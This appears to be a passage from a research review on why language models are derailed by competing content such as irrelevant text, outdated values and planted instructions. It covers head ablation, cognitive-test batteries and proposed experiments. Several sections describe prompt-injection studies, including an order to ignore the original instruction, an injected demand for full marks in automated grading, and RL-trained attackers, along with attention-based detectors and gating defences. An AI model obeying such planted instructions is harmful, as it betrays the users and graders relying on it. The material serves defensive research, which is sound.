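The components are usually attention heads. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has about a thousand of them. A head collects information from earlier positions and adds it to a running list of numbers at the current position, called the residual stream. Each layer also has a feed-forward network, which works on one position at a time and adds its output to the same list. After the last layer, the model turns the list at the final position into a raw score for every possible next token.

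Researchers can test whether the answer depends on a head by ablating the head, which means replacing its output with zeros or with its average output. They can also mask part of the text, so that the head keeps working but receives nothing from that part. Wang used a third method, activation patching, on the redefined words. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) warns that an ablation alone does not prove that a head has a specific role, and that only controls can rule out arbitrary disruption as the cause of the effect.

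### How "Computers are useful" weakens "Berlin"

*The Intrusion Pathway* traces the harm from irrelevant text in five open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In its main example, the researchers put different texts before "The capital of Germany is", which the model has to complete.

| Text before the question | Change in the raw score of "Berlin" (nats) |
|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
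| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Calculator. | −0.2 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

If the other scores stay the same, a drop of 1.1 nats cuts the odds of "Berlin" to a third. The longer sentence about computers did almost as much harm as the false statement about Munich, although it suggests no other capital.

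Some heads do carry words such as "computers" forward to the answer. But that only raises the score of "computers", and the score of "Berlin" fell too. The researchers therefore looked for heads that read the irrelevant text and also contributed less to the right answer when it was there:

intrusion score of a head = mean of a × max(0, c₀ − c₁)

Here a is the share of attention weight that the head gives to the irrelevant text from the final position. The head's direct contribution to the right answer's score is c₀ without that text and c₁ with it. For example, a head that gives the text 30 per cent of its weight, and whose contribution falls from 0.5 to 0.2, scores 0.3 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.09. A head that gives the text no weight scores zero, however much its contribution falls.

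In the highest-scoring heads, called intrusion heads, the output derived from the irrelevant text promoted words from that text but had almost no direct effect on the right answer, "Berlin". That answer lost support because the heads passed on less information from the question.

The researchers then masked the irrelevant text for about ten of these heads, roughly 1 per cent of the total. If a head had given that text 30 per cent of its attention weight, softmax would redistribute the 30 per cent over everything else. For comparison, they replaced the model's whole state at the final position with its state from the same question without the irrelevant text. The table shows how much of the lost accuracy each change restored, averaged over models.

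| Lost accuracy recovered (%) | Ten heads masked | Whole final state replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Sums with irrelevant quantities | 57.3 | 96.7 |
| Sums with one irrelevant sentence | 58.5 | 108.8 |
| Questions about several passages, with extra passages | 48.5 | 85.5 |
| Medical questions, with extra abstracts | 63.3 | 99.3 |
| Average | 56.9 | 97.6 |

We can infer little about the cause from the 97.6 per cent figure, because the researchers replaced the state when only two layers remained. They were therefore copying in an almost finished answer from a model that had not been given the distractor.

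The 57 per cent figure is more informative, but it is less reliable than it looks. For the medical questions, the average falls from 63 to 45 per cent when it includes only settings with results for every intervention. Masking also had very little effect on the simple factual prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, irrelevant text lowered the right answer's score by about 1.5 to 1.9 nats, and masking ten heads restored less than 0.02 nats. Small gains may add up when the model writes a longer answer, but the paper does not explain the difference.

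### Reading the useful text and ignoring the rest

A mask would be of little use if it also stopped the model from using evidence. The researchers separately ranked heads by how well they retrieved the answer from a helpful sentence. In each model, the top 20 retrieval heads and the top 20 intrusion heads had between three and six in common. The two groups are largely distinct, but they overlap more than they would by chance, which would produce less than one shared head. The mask in the table deliberately left the strongest retrieval heads unmasked. When the researchers masked all of the top 20 intrusion heads, including the shared ones, the recovery fell to 31 per cent.

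When the prompt included a helpful sentence, masking the heads that were only on the retrieval list lowered the right answer's score in Llama-3.1-8B by 0.49 nats, while masking those only on the intrusion list lowered it by 0.06. The difference was similar in Mistral-7B and GPT-2 XL, and smaller in Qwen2.5-7B. In Pythia-6.9B, masking the intrusion heads lowered the score slightly more than masking the retrieval heads.

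When the researchers repeated the ranking in base models on six tasks, from factual questions to arithmetic and medical abstracts, at least nine of the top ten intrusion heads were the same each time. This is good evidence that different distractors act through a common set of heads. However, only six of the ten heads masked in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B were the same as in the base version, so results from base models may not carry over to instruction-tuned models.

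### Copying the wrong answer may involve other heads

Irrelevant text in a prompt can also make a model repeat a word from it. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, studied prompts such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", where "Tokyo" competes with the right answer, "Beijing". The prompts covered 19 kinds of relation, including capitals, typical colours and parts of objects. For each kind, they searched Llama-3.1-8B for the 80 attention heads whose ablation most improved the right answer's lead over the competing word. They also searched using all the relations together.

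The general set shared an average of 33 heads with each specific set, against about six expected by chance, and 75 of its 80 heads appeared in at least one specific set. Ablating the general set worked about as well as ablating the set for the relation being tested. But each specific set still worked best on its own relation and worst on unrelated ones, so the sets shared a core of heads and were partly specialised. On average, ablation increased the right answer's lead by about 1.5 times as much as the distractor had reduced it, so the heads must also affect the choice of answer in other ways.

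The copying heads may not be the intrusion heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, *The Intrusion Pathway* found no overlap between its top 20 intrusion heads and an earlier set of 36 copying heads. This counts against the idea that one small group of heads handles both copying and intrusion, but it does not show that the model separates the two functions, because chance alone would give an average overlap of only 0.7 heads. The earlier set also came only from country–capital prompts, so a comparison with Zheng and Shi's general set would be fairer.

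Hints in multiple-choice questions provide another example of a shared mechanism. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) describes a small set of heads behind models' tendency to choose an answer that the prompt suggests. Some of these heads read the suggested letter and others pass it on. According to *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026), the same two heads in a Llama model ranked highest whichever type of hint the researchers left out of the search. These recurring heads may not account for most of the behaviour, however. In one test, patching three of the reading heads reversed 17 of 76 changed answers, while patching three random heads from the same layers reversed 10.

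### Where attention goes during a prompt injection

In 2024, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, reported that an injection draws some heads away from the original instruction and towards the planted one. To find these heads, they gave models a simple instruction, to say a certain word, followed by one of 30 ordinary sentences. In the attacked version, the sentence ended with an order to ignore the instruction and say something else. They measured how much weight each head gave to the original instruction from the last token of the prompt, and kept a head only if:

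normal mean − 4 × normal SD > attacked mean + 4 × attacked SD

SD is the standard deviation, so the condition requires a very wide gap between normal and attacked prompts. In Llama-3-8B, roughly three heads, or about 0.3 per cent, met the condition. Their average attention to the instruction then served as a detector for other attacks. Given one normal and one attacked text, it identified the attacked one 98.6 per cent of the time, compared with 82.1 per cent for an average over all heads.

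An attention head can respond to an attack without contributing to its success. Hung and colleagues compared prompts with and without an attack, so their test would also select a head that responds to anything resembling an instruction, even if the model then refused the planted one. They did find that more successful types of attack drew more attention away from the original instruction, but they did not ablate (switch off) any heads. *BASIS* (2026) uses attention to detect separately whether an injection is present and whether it succeeds. Results on jailbreaks, in which a user disguises a harmful request to get around safety training, suggest that this distinction matters. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), the disguise drew as much attention when the model refused as when it complied, but ablating carefully selected heads reduced compliance.

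In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide causal evidence for injections. They gave each attention head adjustable gates, which multiply its weight on untrusted text by a factor between 0 and 1 before softmax makes the weights add up to one. They trained only these factors, then used reinforcement learning to train attackers against the models. With the gates, the best attacker's success rate fell from 97 to 10 per cent against OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and from 99 to 1 per cent against Llama-3.3-70B, while scores on ordinary benchmarks changed little.

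How heads read the planted text therefore affects whether the model obeys it. But the gates covered every head, and Shilov and colleagues describe instruction following as spread over many heads and layers, so the result does not identify a few heads as responsible. The gates also receive a label that marks each token as trusted or untrusted. If the role-probe findings are right, the model loses track of this same information. The experiment therefore can't show whether the model obeys planted text because it mistakes the source or because it fails to hold back a response.

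In Llama-3.1-8B, 17 of the 20 top intrusion heads are in the last third of the layers, whereas the heads that Hung and colleagues found are mostly in the early or middle layers. Distraction and injection may work differently, or the difference may come from how the heads were selected, because the intrusion score favours heads that write directly to the answer, which tend to be in late layers. *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) compared only types of conflict, and found that clashes between system and user and clashes involving social cues, such as appeals to authority, left distinct patterns in a model's internal activity. However, artificially adding the social-cue patterns made the model follow instructions better regardless of who gave them, so the two types of conflict may share some later processing.

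### The same attention in failures and successes

A pattern can't explain a failure if it is just as common when the model succeeds. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, found such a pattern in a study of forbidden words. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave one-word answers to 2,500 questions and was told not to use the obvious answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. Rana first measured P₀, the probability of the obvious answer without the ban, and then collected 16 answers per question with the ban.

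The model used the forbidden word in 5 per cent of answers when P₀ was below 0.2 and in 44 per cent when it was 0.8 or more. The fitted curve was:

P(forbidden word) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(2.95 − 2.76 × P₀))

Stronger habits were therefore harder to override, as with the redefined words, although individual questions varied widely around the curve. When P₀ was at least 0.8, the ban lowered the word's probability by an average of 0.90 in successes and 0.19 in failures. Part of this gap follows from the definition of a failure, since the word must still have been probable for the model to give it. The ban raised the word's probability in 27 per cent of failures and 13 per cent of successes.

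The model gave the forbidden word in the ban more attention than "Do not" in 90 per cent of failures and 93 per cent of successes, so this pattern alone does not explain the failures. The first version of the paper did not measure how common the pattern was in successes.

The difference appeared in the last six of the model's 28 layers. Feed-forward networks raised the forbidden word's score, and attention lowered it. For the strongest habits, the final layer's feed-forward network added 12.4 to the score in failures and 9.7 in successes, while attention subtracted 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes. Patching in a single layer's attention output from a run without the ban had little effect. Patching in the whole residual stream at the last layer raised the word's probability by 0.38 in successes, so the ban's effect was present in the stream by then. Searching only attention heads could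 miss much of this conflict.

However, Rana averaged attention over all the heads in each layer, which could hide a few important ones. Hung and colleagues' detector worked much better with three heads than with all of them. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025), which also studied forbidden concepts, reports that a small set of heads had most of the influence.

Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *Important** You should give me full credits!*, also averaged attention over all heads. They studied automatic grading with Qwen3-4B, using a student's answer that contained an order to award full marks, and tried three warnings in the prompt. A warning before the answer, telling the model to treat what followed as data, cut attention to the order by 54.5 per cent. A warning after the answer cut it by only 32 per cent, although that warning received more attention itself (0.090 of the total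 weight, compared with 0.073). These figures don't show whether either warning made the grade fairer.

Position may explain the result better. Each token can use only earlier positions, so only a warning placed before the answer can change how the model processes the injected order.

### Finding the right item and misreading it

Competition between similar items seems to involve another problem. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) tested 15 models on the N-back task, in which the model reads a stream of letters and judges whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. A letter that repeats at a slightly different distance is called a lure and, like an outdated value, has the right form but the wrong position. With N set to 2, the typical model accepted as matches 79 per cent of the lures next to the right position and 4 per cent of other non-matching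 letters.

When models missed a real match, the most important attention heads usually attended to the right letter, and favoured a neighbouring one in only 7 to 16 per cent of misses. When models accepted a lure, the heads tended to attend to it. But a simple classifier could detect from the models' internal activity that the lure was in the wrong position, so the models failed to use information they had encoded.

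Gong then compared how two changes affected the models' sensitivity, which is zero when a model can't tell matches from non-matches. The unmodified models' median sensitivity was 2.57 on the easiest version of the task. Sharpening the main heads' attention, the kind of adjustment that nearly eliminated dilution in the softmax calculation, raised sensitivity by a median of 0.05. Removing half of the information that identified the other items' letters raised it by 0.60. Most of the harm therefore comes from the content that gets mixed in, so where the heads attend is a poor guide to this failure.

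### An experiment on shared heads

None of these studies tests whether the same heads contribute to several of the failures in one model, and apparently no other published experiment does either. Zheng and Shi's method would suit this test well, with different failures in place of their 19 relations.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would be a sensible first choice, because researchers have already mapped attention heads in its base version. It would do five text tasks: use a redefined word, answer a question after an irrelevant sentence, report the latest of several values, summarise a document that contains a planted instruction, and keep following a system-prompt rule after several turns. Each item needs a right answer and a tempting wrong answer, both one token long, and a neutral version of the same length that has no conflict. Every task could then use the score S from the doctor experiment,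 which is the log probability of the right answer minus that of the tempting wrong answer.

1. Keep only items that the model gets right in the neutral version and that show clear interference in the conflict version.
2. On half of the items for each task, find the 20 heads whose ablation reduces interference the most. Use the same criterion everywhere, so that differences between the sets can't come from the method of selection.
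3. Ablate each set on the other half of the items, in all five tasks.
4. Repeat with random heads from the same layers, and check that the model still uses helpful text and follows instructions that the user gives openly.

For heads found on task A and tested on task B:

recovery = (S with the heads ablated − S in conflict) ÷ (S in neutral − S in conflict)

If S is 6 in the neutral version and 2 in the conflict version, and ablation raises the conflict value to 3, the recovery is 25 per cent.

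| Hypothesis | Expected result |
|---|---|
| One weakness | Heads from any task recover almost as much on the other tasks as on their own |
| Separate weaknesses | Heads recover a lot on their own task and no more than random heads on the others |
| Partly shared weaknesses | Heads transfer within groups, such as irrelevant sentences and outdated values, but little between groups |
| General disruption | Ablation also changes neutral items and openly given instructions, so transfer proves nothing |

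Recovery is a better measure than the number of heads two sets share, because different heads can perform the same function. This redundancy could also hide a shared mechanism, especially in larger models. Gong found that ablating the ten most important heads did less damage as models grew, which suggests that the function was spread over more heads. The experiment would therefore need sets of several sizes, and Rana's results are a reason to repeat it with feed-forward networks.

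Even a head that transferred to every task might only detect conflicts rather than resolve them. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that removing the signal of a conflict also removes the need to resolve it, so a head that detects conflicts can look like one that resolves them. Measuring how much each head directly adds to the right answer and to the rival answer would help distinguish the two kinds of head.

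The failures could also share a control mechanism that is too weak, in which case there may be no harmful heads to remove. The same experiment should therefore also look for heads whose ablation makes failures more common, like the features in InternVL that suppressed Stroop errors. If the failures do share this weakness, ablating the heads that provide the control should increase interference in all five tasks and leave performance on the neutral versions unchanged.

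## Do models that fail one test also fail the others?

If one weakness caused all these failures, models that do badly on one test should do badly on the others, even after controlling for general capability. Researchers can check this by comparing the same models' scores on several tests, without looking inside the models.

### Why a raw correlation is not enough

Suppose that, across a large set of models, scores on a Stroop test and a prompt injection test have a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This looks like a shared weakness. But suppose each test also has a correlation of 0.7 with general capability. Capability alone would then produce a correlation of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 between the two tests. The partial correlation removes this part:

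partial correlation = (r₁₂ − r₁c × r₂c) ÷ √((1 − r₁c²) × (1 − r₂c²))

= (0.50 − 0.49) ÷ (1 − 0.49) ≈ 0.02

Here r₁₂ is the correlation between the two tests, and r₁c and r₂c are their correlations with capability. Among equally capable models, a good Stroop score would therefore barely help predict the injection score. If the correlation between the tests were 0.7, the partial correlation would be 0.41, and a shared weakness would be a serious possibility.

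Controlling for capability can remove too little or too much. Parameter count ignores improvements in training, so some of capability's influence remains after controlling for it. Benchmark scores are a more complete measure, but resisting a habitual answer probably helps on ordinary benchmarks too, so controlling for them could remove part of the ability being studied. Psychologists make similar corrections. *Age-related change in inhibitory processes when controlling working memory capacity* (2025), a study of children, controls for processing speed because most tests of inhibition measure response times.

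Several sizes of Qwen3 share much of their training, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models would.

### Fifty-four models on 13 psychological tests

The broadest set of scores comes from *CogBattery*, which gave text versions of 13 psychological tests to 54 open-weight models from 23 families. The models had 0.36 to 141 billion parameters, and all but three answered without a reasoning trace. The tests cover working memory, cognitive control, memory for lists and sources, reasoning about other people's beliefs, and confidence in one's own answers. The human results come from earlier studies.

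Four of the tests are relevant here. In the Stroop test, a written label replaces the ink colour. In the flanker test, the model reports the direction of the middle arrow in a row. In the go/no-go test, it must answer PRESS for one colour and WITHHOLD otherwise. In the 2-back test, it says whether each letter matches the one two places earlier.

On the Stroop test, the models' average accuracy fell from 92.6 per cent on congruent trials to 55.5 per cent on incongruent ones, while people's fell from 97.6 to 92.5 per cent. The other tests gave a less consistent picture:

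| Percentage points | People | All models | Models' excess over people (95% interval) | Excess in models that passed a basic check | Excess in the nine largest models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroop: extra errors under conflict | 5.1 | 37.1 | 32.0 (24.7 to 44.8) | 34.8 | 4.3 |
| Flanker: extra errors under conflict | 5.9 | 12.5 | 6.5 (−0.6 to 13.7) | 31.9 | 10.0 |
| Go/no-go: presses on "withhold" trials | 21.4 | 25.4 | 4.0 (−6.5 to 19.1) | −4.9 | −21.4 |
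| 2-back: false matches on ordinary letters | 7.1 | 32.8 | 25.7 (15.9 to 34.1) | 26.6 | 35.1 |

Overall, flanker and go/no-go errors did not reliably exceed the human rates. The flanker average is misleading, though, because 36 of the 54 models did no better than chance even when all the arrows agreed, and a model that guesses in both conditions shows no interference. Among the other 18, the excess over the human rate was almost as large as in the Stroop test.

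The same explanation doesn't work for go/no-go, because 45 models passed its basic check and wrongly pressed slightly less often than people did. The text version has no time pressure or physical button, and these may be most of what makes it hard not to press. If so, the text version contains no prepotent response for the models to resist.

The nine largest models, with at least 27 billion parameters, showed little more Stroop interference than people and never pressed wrongly, but they still accepted far too many letters in the 2-back test. Nine models are too few for precise estimates, and the intervals run from −3.1 to 14.2 points for their Stroop excess and from 9.5 to 64.4 for 2-back. Even so, the Stroop and 2-back errors do not seem to disappear together as models grow. The 2-back errors in the table may not be interference, since ordinary letters are less tempting than near-miss lures.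 The models also accepted real matches only 4.8 points more often than lures, compared with 36.7 points for people.

### One broad dimension, closely tied to size

The researchers used principal component analysis to find out which scores go together. Its first component is the weighted sum of the 13 scores that captures the most variation between models. It captured 39 per cent, whereas with 13 unrelated tests it would capture 8 per cent or slightly more. The component correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of the parameter count. After the researchers removed the effect of size from every score, the first component still captured 27 per cent, so the tests share something besides size, such as the quality of a model's training.

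This broad dimension can make unrelated tests look related. In models, Stroop accuracy had a correlation of 0.44 with digit span, a test of repeating lists of digits, compared with 0.06 in people. The first component captures 39 per cent of the variation, so its squared correlation with a test averages 0.39, and it alone would give two typical tests a correlation of about 0.39. If Stroop and digit span are typical, their correlation after controlling for this component is about (0.44 − 0.39) ÷ (1 − 0.39) = 0.08. This rough estimate suggests that the link between memory and Stroop performance in models mostly reflects general capability.

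If models have a separate control ability, their scores on the Stroop, flanker and go/no-go tests should help predict one another. *CogBattery* puts these three tests in one group and sorts the rest into four others, such as working memory. It left out one model family at a time and predicted the family's score on each test from the first component of the other 12 tests. Adding the average of the other tests in the same group reduced the prediction error by 3.0 per cent, with an interval from −5.9 to 6.0. *CogBattery* also tried all 600,600 ways of dividing the tests into groups of the same sizes, and 14.6 per cent of them reduced the error at least as much. The cognitive groups were therefore not reliably better than random groups at predicting scores.

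This method could probably have detected groups as distinct as those in people. When the researchers simulated scores with groups of that strength, in 97 of 100 simulations at most 5 per cent of random groupings matched the real one. But the analysis pools all five groups, so it could have missed a link between the control tests alone. It also uses overall accuracy, which for the Stroop test averages congruent and incongruent trials, so it does not measure interference separately. In a second analysis, which used a more specific measure for 12 of the tests, including the extra errors under conflict, the groups again gave no reliable benefit.

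*CogBattery* has other limits:

- It tested no closed models.
- Each model gave one response to each item.
- Nobody gave the text versions to people, so some of the differences may come from the adaptation.
- The published test materials may have appeared in the models' training data.

None of the tests contains a planted instruction, a long irrelevant document or a stream of updated values, and this is the largest gap in the evidence on whether a single weakness causes the failures.

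### Good memory without good control

People with good working memory also tend to have good control. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same is true of six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 families, using 30 versions of the prompts.

| Approximate accuracy (%) | People | Six models |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating 50 digits | 0 | 99–100 |
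| Recalling items while checking sums | 53 | 92–99 |
| Recalling words while judging sentences | 48 | 66–98 |
| Flanker test under conflict | 93–96 | 40–60 |
| Card sorting with the human instructions | 77 | 12–32 |

In the card sorting test, the participant matches cards by colour, shape or number without knowing which rule applies. After each card, the participant learns whether the choice was right. The rule occasionally changes without warning.

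De Langis and colleagues conclude that control limits these models more than memory does. They also report that memory and control did not correlate across models the way they do in people. However, with only six models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a fairly strong one.

The card sorting errors don't look like a failure to suppress a habit either. Sticking with the old rule after it has changed would be the equivalent of reading the word in a Stroop test, but the models did this on only 2 to 9 per cent of trials, compared with 12 per cent for people. They made other errors on 60 to 81 per cent of trials, compared with 9 per cent for people. As the researchers acknowledge, the models mostly failed to learn the rule, so they had little to override.

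Training a model to reason improved its score on one control test but not on the other. On conflicting flanker trials, Llama-3.1-8B scored 47 per cent and a version trained to reason scored 91 per cent. On card sorting with the human instructions, the ordinary version scored 31 per cent and the reasoning version scored 14 per cent. The two versions did about equally well when the prompt explained the strategy. The reasoning traces for card sorting often reached the limit of 30,000 tokens without an answer, and some included invented cards or contradicted the instructions.

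The ordinary Llama model scored 94 per cent when the letters agreed, so it resembles the 18 models in *CogBattery* that could do the basic task. Those models also made many more errors under conflict than people did. The large flanker effect is therefore consistent with their results, although it may seem to conflict with the *CogBattery* average.

### Is resisting interference one ability in people?

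Psychologists have argued over a similar question for decades. Friedman and Miyake measured resistance to habits, distractors and proactive interference, using three tests for each. The correlations between individual tests were 0.23 or lower, but correlations this low don't rule out common abilities. If an ability accounts for a fifth of the variation in each of two tests, and the tests share nothing else, their correlation is only 0.20.

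Friedman and Miyake therefore used latent-variable analysis, which estimates the correlations between the abilities from what each set of tests has in common:

| Pair of abilities | Estimated correlation |
|---|---|
| Holding back habits and resisting distractors | 0.67 |
| Holding back habits and resisting proactive interference | −0.04 |
| Resisting distractors and resisting proactive interference | 0.05 |

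They suggest that the first two abilities both depend on keeping the goal of the task active. In a language model, the counterpart would be how strongly the instruction influences the answer. If models resembled people in this respect, those that resisted trained habits would also tend to resist irrelevant text, but they might be no better than other models at ignoring outdated values.

The near-zero results could have come from poor measurement. Two of the three original scores for proactive interference were almost pure noise, with reliabilities of 0.08 and 0.12, where 1 is perfect. Friedman and Miyake rebuilt the measure from more reliable component scores and got the same result. The new measure was not all noise, because it also predicted how often people had unwanted thoughts.

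In *The reliability paradox*, Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) explain why tests like these often fail to separate individuals. An effect is robust in an experiment if nearly everyone shows it to a similar degree, but a test can rank people only if they differ. Reliability, in the sense of ranking people consistently, is:

reliability = variance between people ÷ (variance between people + error variance + variance between sessions)

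In one of their experiments, the typical measurement error for flanker interference was 15 milliseconds. If people's true scores had a standard deviation of 30 milliseconds, and scores did not shift overall between sessions, reliability would be 900 ÷ (900 + 225) = 0.80. The actual reliability was 0.40, which corresponds to a standard deviation in true scores of about 12 milliseconds. In the two groups of students who took the tests twice, three weeks apart, reliability was 0.60 and 0.66 for Stroop interference and 0.40 and 0.57 for flanker interference.

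Unreliable scores make correlations look weaker than they are. A standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For the extra response times in the Stroop and flanker tests, the correction raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.25, which is still weak for two tests that are supposed to measure the same ability.

Better measurement has not settled whether these tests depend on a common ability. Rey-Mermet, Gade and Oberauer, in *Should we stop thinking about inhibition?* (2018), had reliable scores from younger and older adults but still found only weak correlations between tests. A model with separate factors for holding back habits and resisting distractors fitted best but explained little of the variation. Older adults were worse than younger ones at holding back habits and better at resisting distractors, which is hard to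 explain if both depend on one ability. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* (2023) reported modified tests, including a flanker test, that gave reliable scores for individuals in under 100 trials. Researchers can therefore make the tests more reliable, but doing so may not reveal a common ability.

For language models, reliability is less of a problem, because a tiny model and a very large one differ far more than two students do. In *CogBattery*, the reliability of the accuracy scores was at least 0.87 for every test except one about betting on answers. Reliability could be lower in a comparison of the leading models alone. If they all score near 100 per cent, chance errors could determine their ranking.

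### How the failures respond to the same changes

Correlations are unavailable for most of the failures, but experiments have made similar changes to many of the tasks. A dash in the table means that a combination has no comparable results.

| Failure | Larger model | Reasoning trace | More text or items | Warning or reminder | Main studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the word or its neighbours | Mostly better | Large gain on the flanker test | Much worse on long mixed lists | Telling the model to ignore the word may backfire | Patel and colleagues; Wang and colleagues; Teker and colleagues; de Langis and colleagues |
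| Other trained habits | Mixed | Usually helps | – | Little help with redefined constants | Wang; McKenzie and colleagues; Stringli and colleagues |
| Using irrelevant text | Better, then levels off | Mixed | Usually worse if the text resembles the task | – | Lee and colleagues; Yang and colleagues |
| Obeying stray instructions | Worse in Qwen3 | Worse in dense Qwen3 models, better in mixture-of-experts ones | – | – | Su and colleagues |
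| Obeying planted instructions | Unclear | Better or slightly worse, depending on the model | – | Reduces attention to the order; effect on the answer unknown | Anthropic; Li and colleagues |
| Reporting outdated values | Better | Helped in one of four pairs of models | Worse with more old values, hardly affected by other entries | Gain of under 10 points | Wang and Sun |
| Breaking an early rule | Little change in Qwen3 | – | Worse with a rival request, often stable without one | Large improvement | Kariyappa and Suh; Zhu and Yuan; Liu, Jang and colleagues |

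The clearest contrast between the tests is in how results changed with model size. Larger models were better at ignoring outdated values, but the larger Qwen3 models were worse at ignoring stray instructions. Both studies tested the smallest Qwen3 model, which scored higher than the largest Qwen3 model on DistractionIF but was among the very small models whose accuracy fell fastest in *Unable to Forget*.

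As with outdated values, small models are generally worse than larger ones at ignoring irrelevant text that makes no request, so the request in a stray note seems to matter. In *The Distracting Effect* (2025), models with 3 billion parameters were more susceptible to irrelevant passages than larger models in every family tested, including Llama, Qwen and Falcon.

However, the decline with size may be specific to Qwen3. *KCIF* (2024) added instructions that did not apply to the answer, such as "add one if the answer is a number" when the answer was a word. These instructions lowered accuracy by 5 to 20 per cent in small, medium, large and frontier models. The losses differed more clearly by model family. With most of the instructions, Llama models lost 5 to 10 per cent, Qwen and Phi models 20 to 30 per cent, and frontier models 10 to 15 per cent. Unlike in DistractionIF, the instructions came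 from the user, and the model only had to work out that their conditions were not met.

### Could one weakness produce opposite trends?

Opposite trends are possible even if every failure depends on the same ability to follow the main instruction. Whether a model fails also depends on how strongly the competing content pulls on it, and that pull can grow with the model. In this made-up example, the model gives the right answer when its control is stronger than the pull:

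| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 3 | 6 |
| Pull of an outdated value | 5 | 5 |
| Pull of a stray note | 1 | 8 |
| Control minus pull of the outdated value | −2 (fails) | +1 (succeeds) |
| Control minus pull of the stray note | +2 (succeeds) | −2 (fails) |

The large model obeys the note despite having twice as much control, because it recognises the note as a request and the small model barely does. Small Qwen3 models may likewise pass DistractionIF partly by missing the notes. The opposite trends are therefore evidence against the same models failing every test, but they don't rule out a shared weakness in control.

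To separate control from pull, researchers have to measure the pull on its own, as Wang did for redefined words. For stray notes, they could measure it by having the user make the same requests openly.

The effects of reasoning and reminders are harder to reconcile with a shared weakness. Reminders helped far more with early rules than with outdated values, but they should help with every failure if the models were all losing track of the main instruction. Reasoning likewise removed most flanker errors in Llama-3.1-8B but rarely helped with outdated values. One explanation is that a model that breaks an early rule can usually still find the rule, while a model facing hundreds of old values can't tell which is the latest, and a reminder of the task would not solve that problem. Friedman and Miyake found a similar division in people.

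A weakness of this comparison is that nearly every row comes from different models, prompts and scoring rules. The reasoning models in *Unable to Forget* ran out of tokens, so they might have done better with a larger budget.

### The missing comparison

Apparently no published study has tested the same models on ignoring irrelevant text, resisting prompt injection and retrieving a current value from among outdated ones, and then compared their scores after controlling for general capability. *Lost in the Noise* covers many tasks with irrelevant text, but its distractors include no planted instructions. *CogBattery* has the most suitable range of models but includes none of these three kinds of test.

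Such a study would not need an impossible number of models. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a partial correlation ρ at the usual 5 per cent significance level, with one measure of capability as the control, the approximate number is:

n = (2.80 ÷ arctanh ρ)² + 4

By this formula, detecting a partial correlation of 0.5 takes 30 models, and detecting one of 0.3 takes 86. The formula assumes that the models are independent, but the 54 models in *CogBattery* come from only 23 families, so they would be equivalent to fewer than 54 independent models. They might be enough to detect a strong common weakness but could easily be too few to detect a modest one.

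Each test would also need a matched version without the competing content, to separate interference from inability to do the task. DistractionIF and *Unable to Forget* would be practical to start with, because both already run on open models. With matched versions of both, researchers could check whether the models most affected by the competing content on one test are also the most affected on the other.

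## Does a remedy for one failure help with the others?

Training a model against one failure and then measuring the others requires only one model, so there is no need to find enough independent models to compute a correlation. If the other failures become rarer, they may share a weakness with the first, or the extra training may have improved the model generally.

### Ruling out general improvement

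To separate the two explanations, researchers can train a second copy of the model for just as long on the same material without the competing content. These made-up scores show why the copy matters:

| Accuracy (%) | Plain sums | Sums with an irrelevant sentence | Interference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| After training on documents with injected orders | 94 | 72 | 22 |
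| After training on the same documents without the orders | 94 | 71 | 23 |

Interference in sums fell by 8 points after training against injected orders, but it also fell by 7 points in the copy trained without them, so learning to resist orders can account for only 1 point of the drop.

### Does longer reasoning help?

Longer reasoning is the easiest remedy to compare across failures because it requires no further training. Gema and colleagues tested it with trivial counting questions. In a typical one, you have an apple and an orange, and you must count your fruits after reading one to five irrelevant statements about probabilities or irrelevant snippets of Python code. The answer is always 2.

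They varied the length of the reasoning trace in two ways. In the first, they set a budget in the prompt and instructed the model to use all of it. In the second, they set no budget and compared the shortest and longest of five answers to each question.

| Effect of longer reasoning on accuracy | Claude Opus 4 | OpenAI o3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities, set budget | Fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% | Stable | No clear trend |
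| Probabilities, free length | Fell by a similar amount | Fell slightly | Fell from 70% to 30% with five distractors |
| Python code, set budget | Fell from nearly 100% to about 80% | Rose | Stable |

o3 was not simply the better model. On the questions with code, its accuracy stayed below that of Claude Opus 4, even after Claude's decline.

The free-length results are hard to interpret because confusion may cause a model to write more. A set budget avoids this problem, but telling the model to use every token could itself suggest that the question is harder than it looks. In a third version, the prompt allowed the model to stop early, and the Claude models still did worse on the probability questions with larger budgets.

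The harm also depended on the distractor. Statements about philosophy or cognitive biases lowered the models' scores by at most about 2 percentage points. On Shi and colleagues' school problems, which contain an irrelevant sentence, longer reasoning barely changed the scores of three newer models, although their reasoning traces stayed under 1,000 tokens.

A remedy for one failure can make another worse, even in the same model. In the clearest comparison, longer reasoning made Claude Sonnet 4 better at using redefined symbols but worse at counting two objects among distractors. The two failures could still share a cause, since longer reasoning gives the model more chances both to apply the instruction and to work on irrelevant material.

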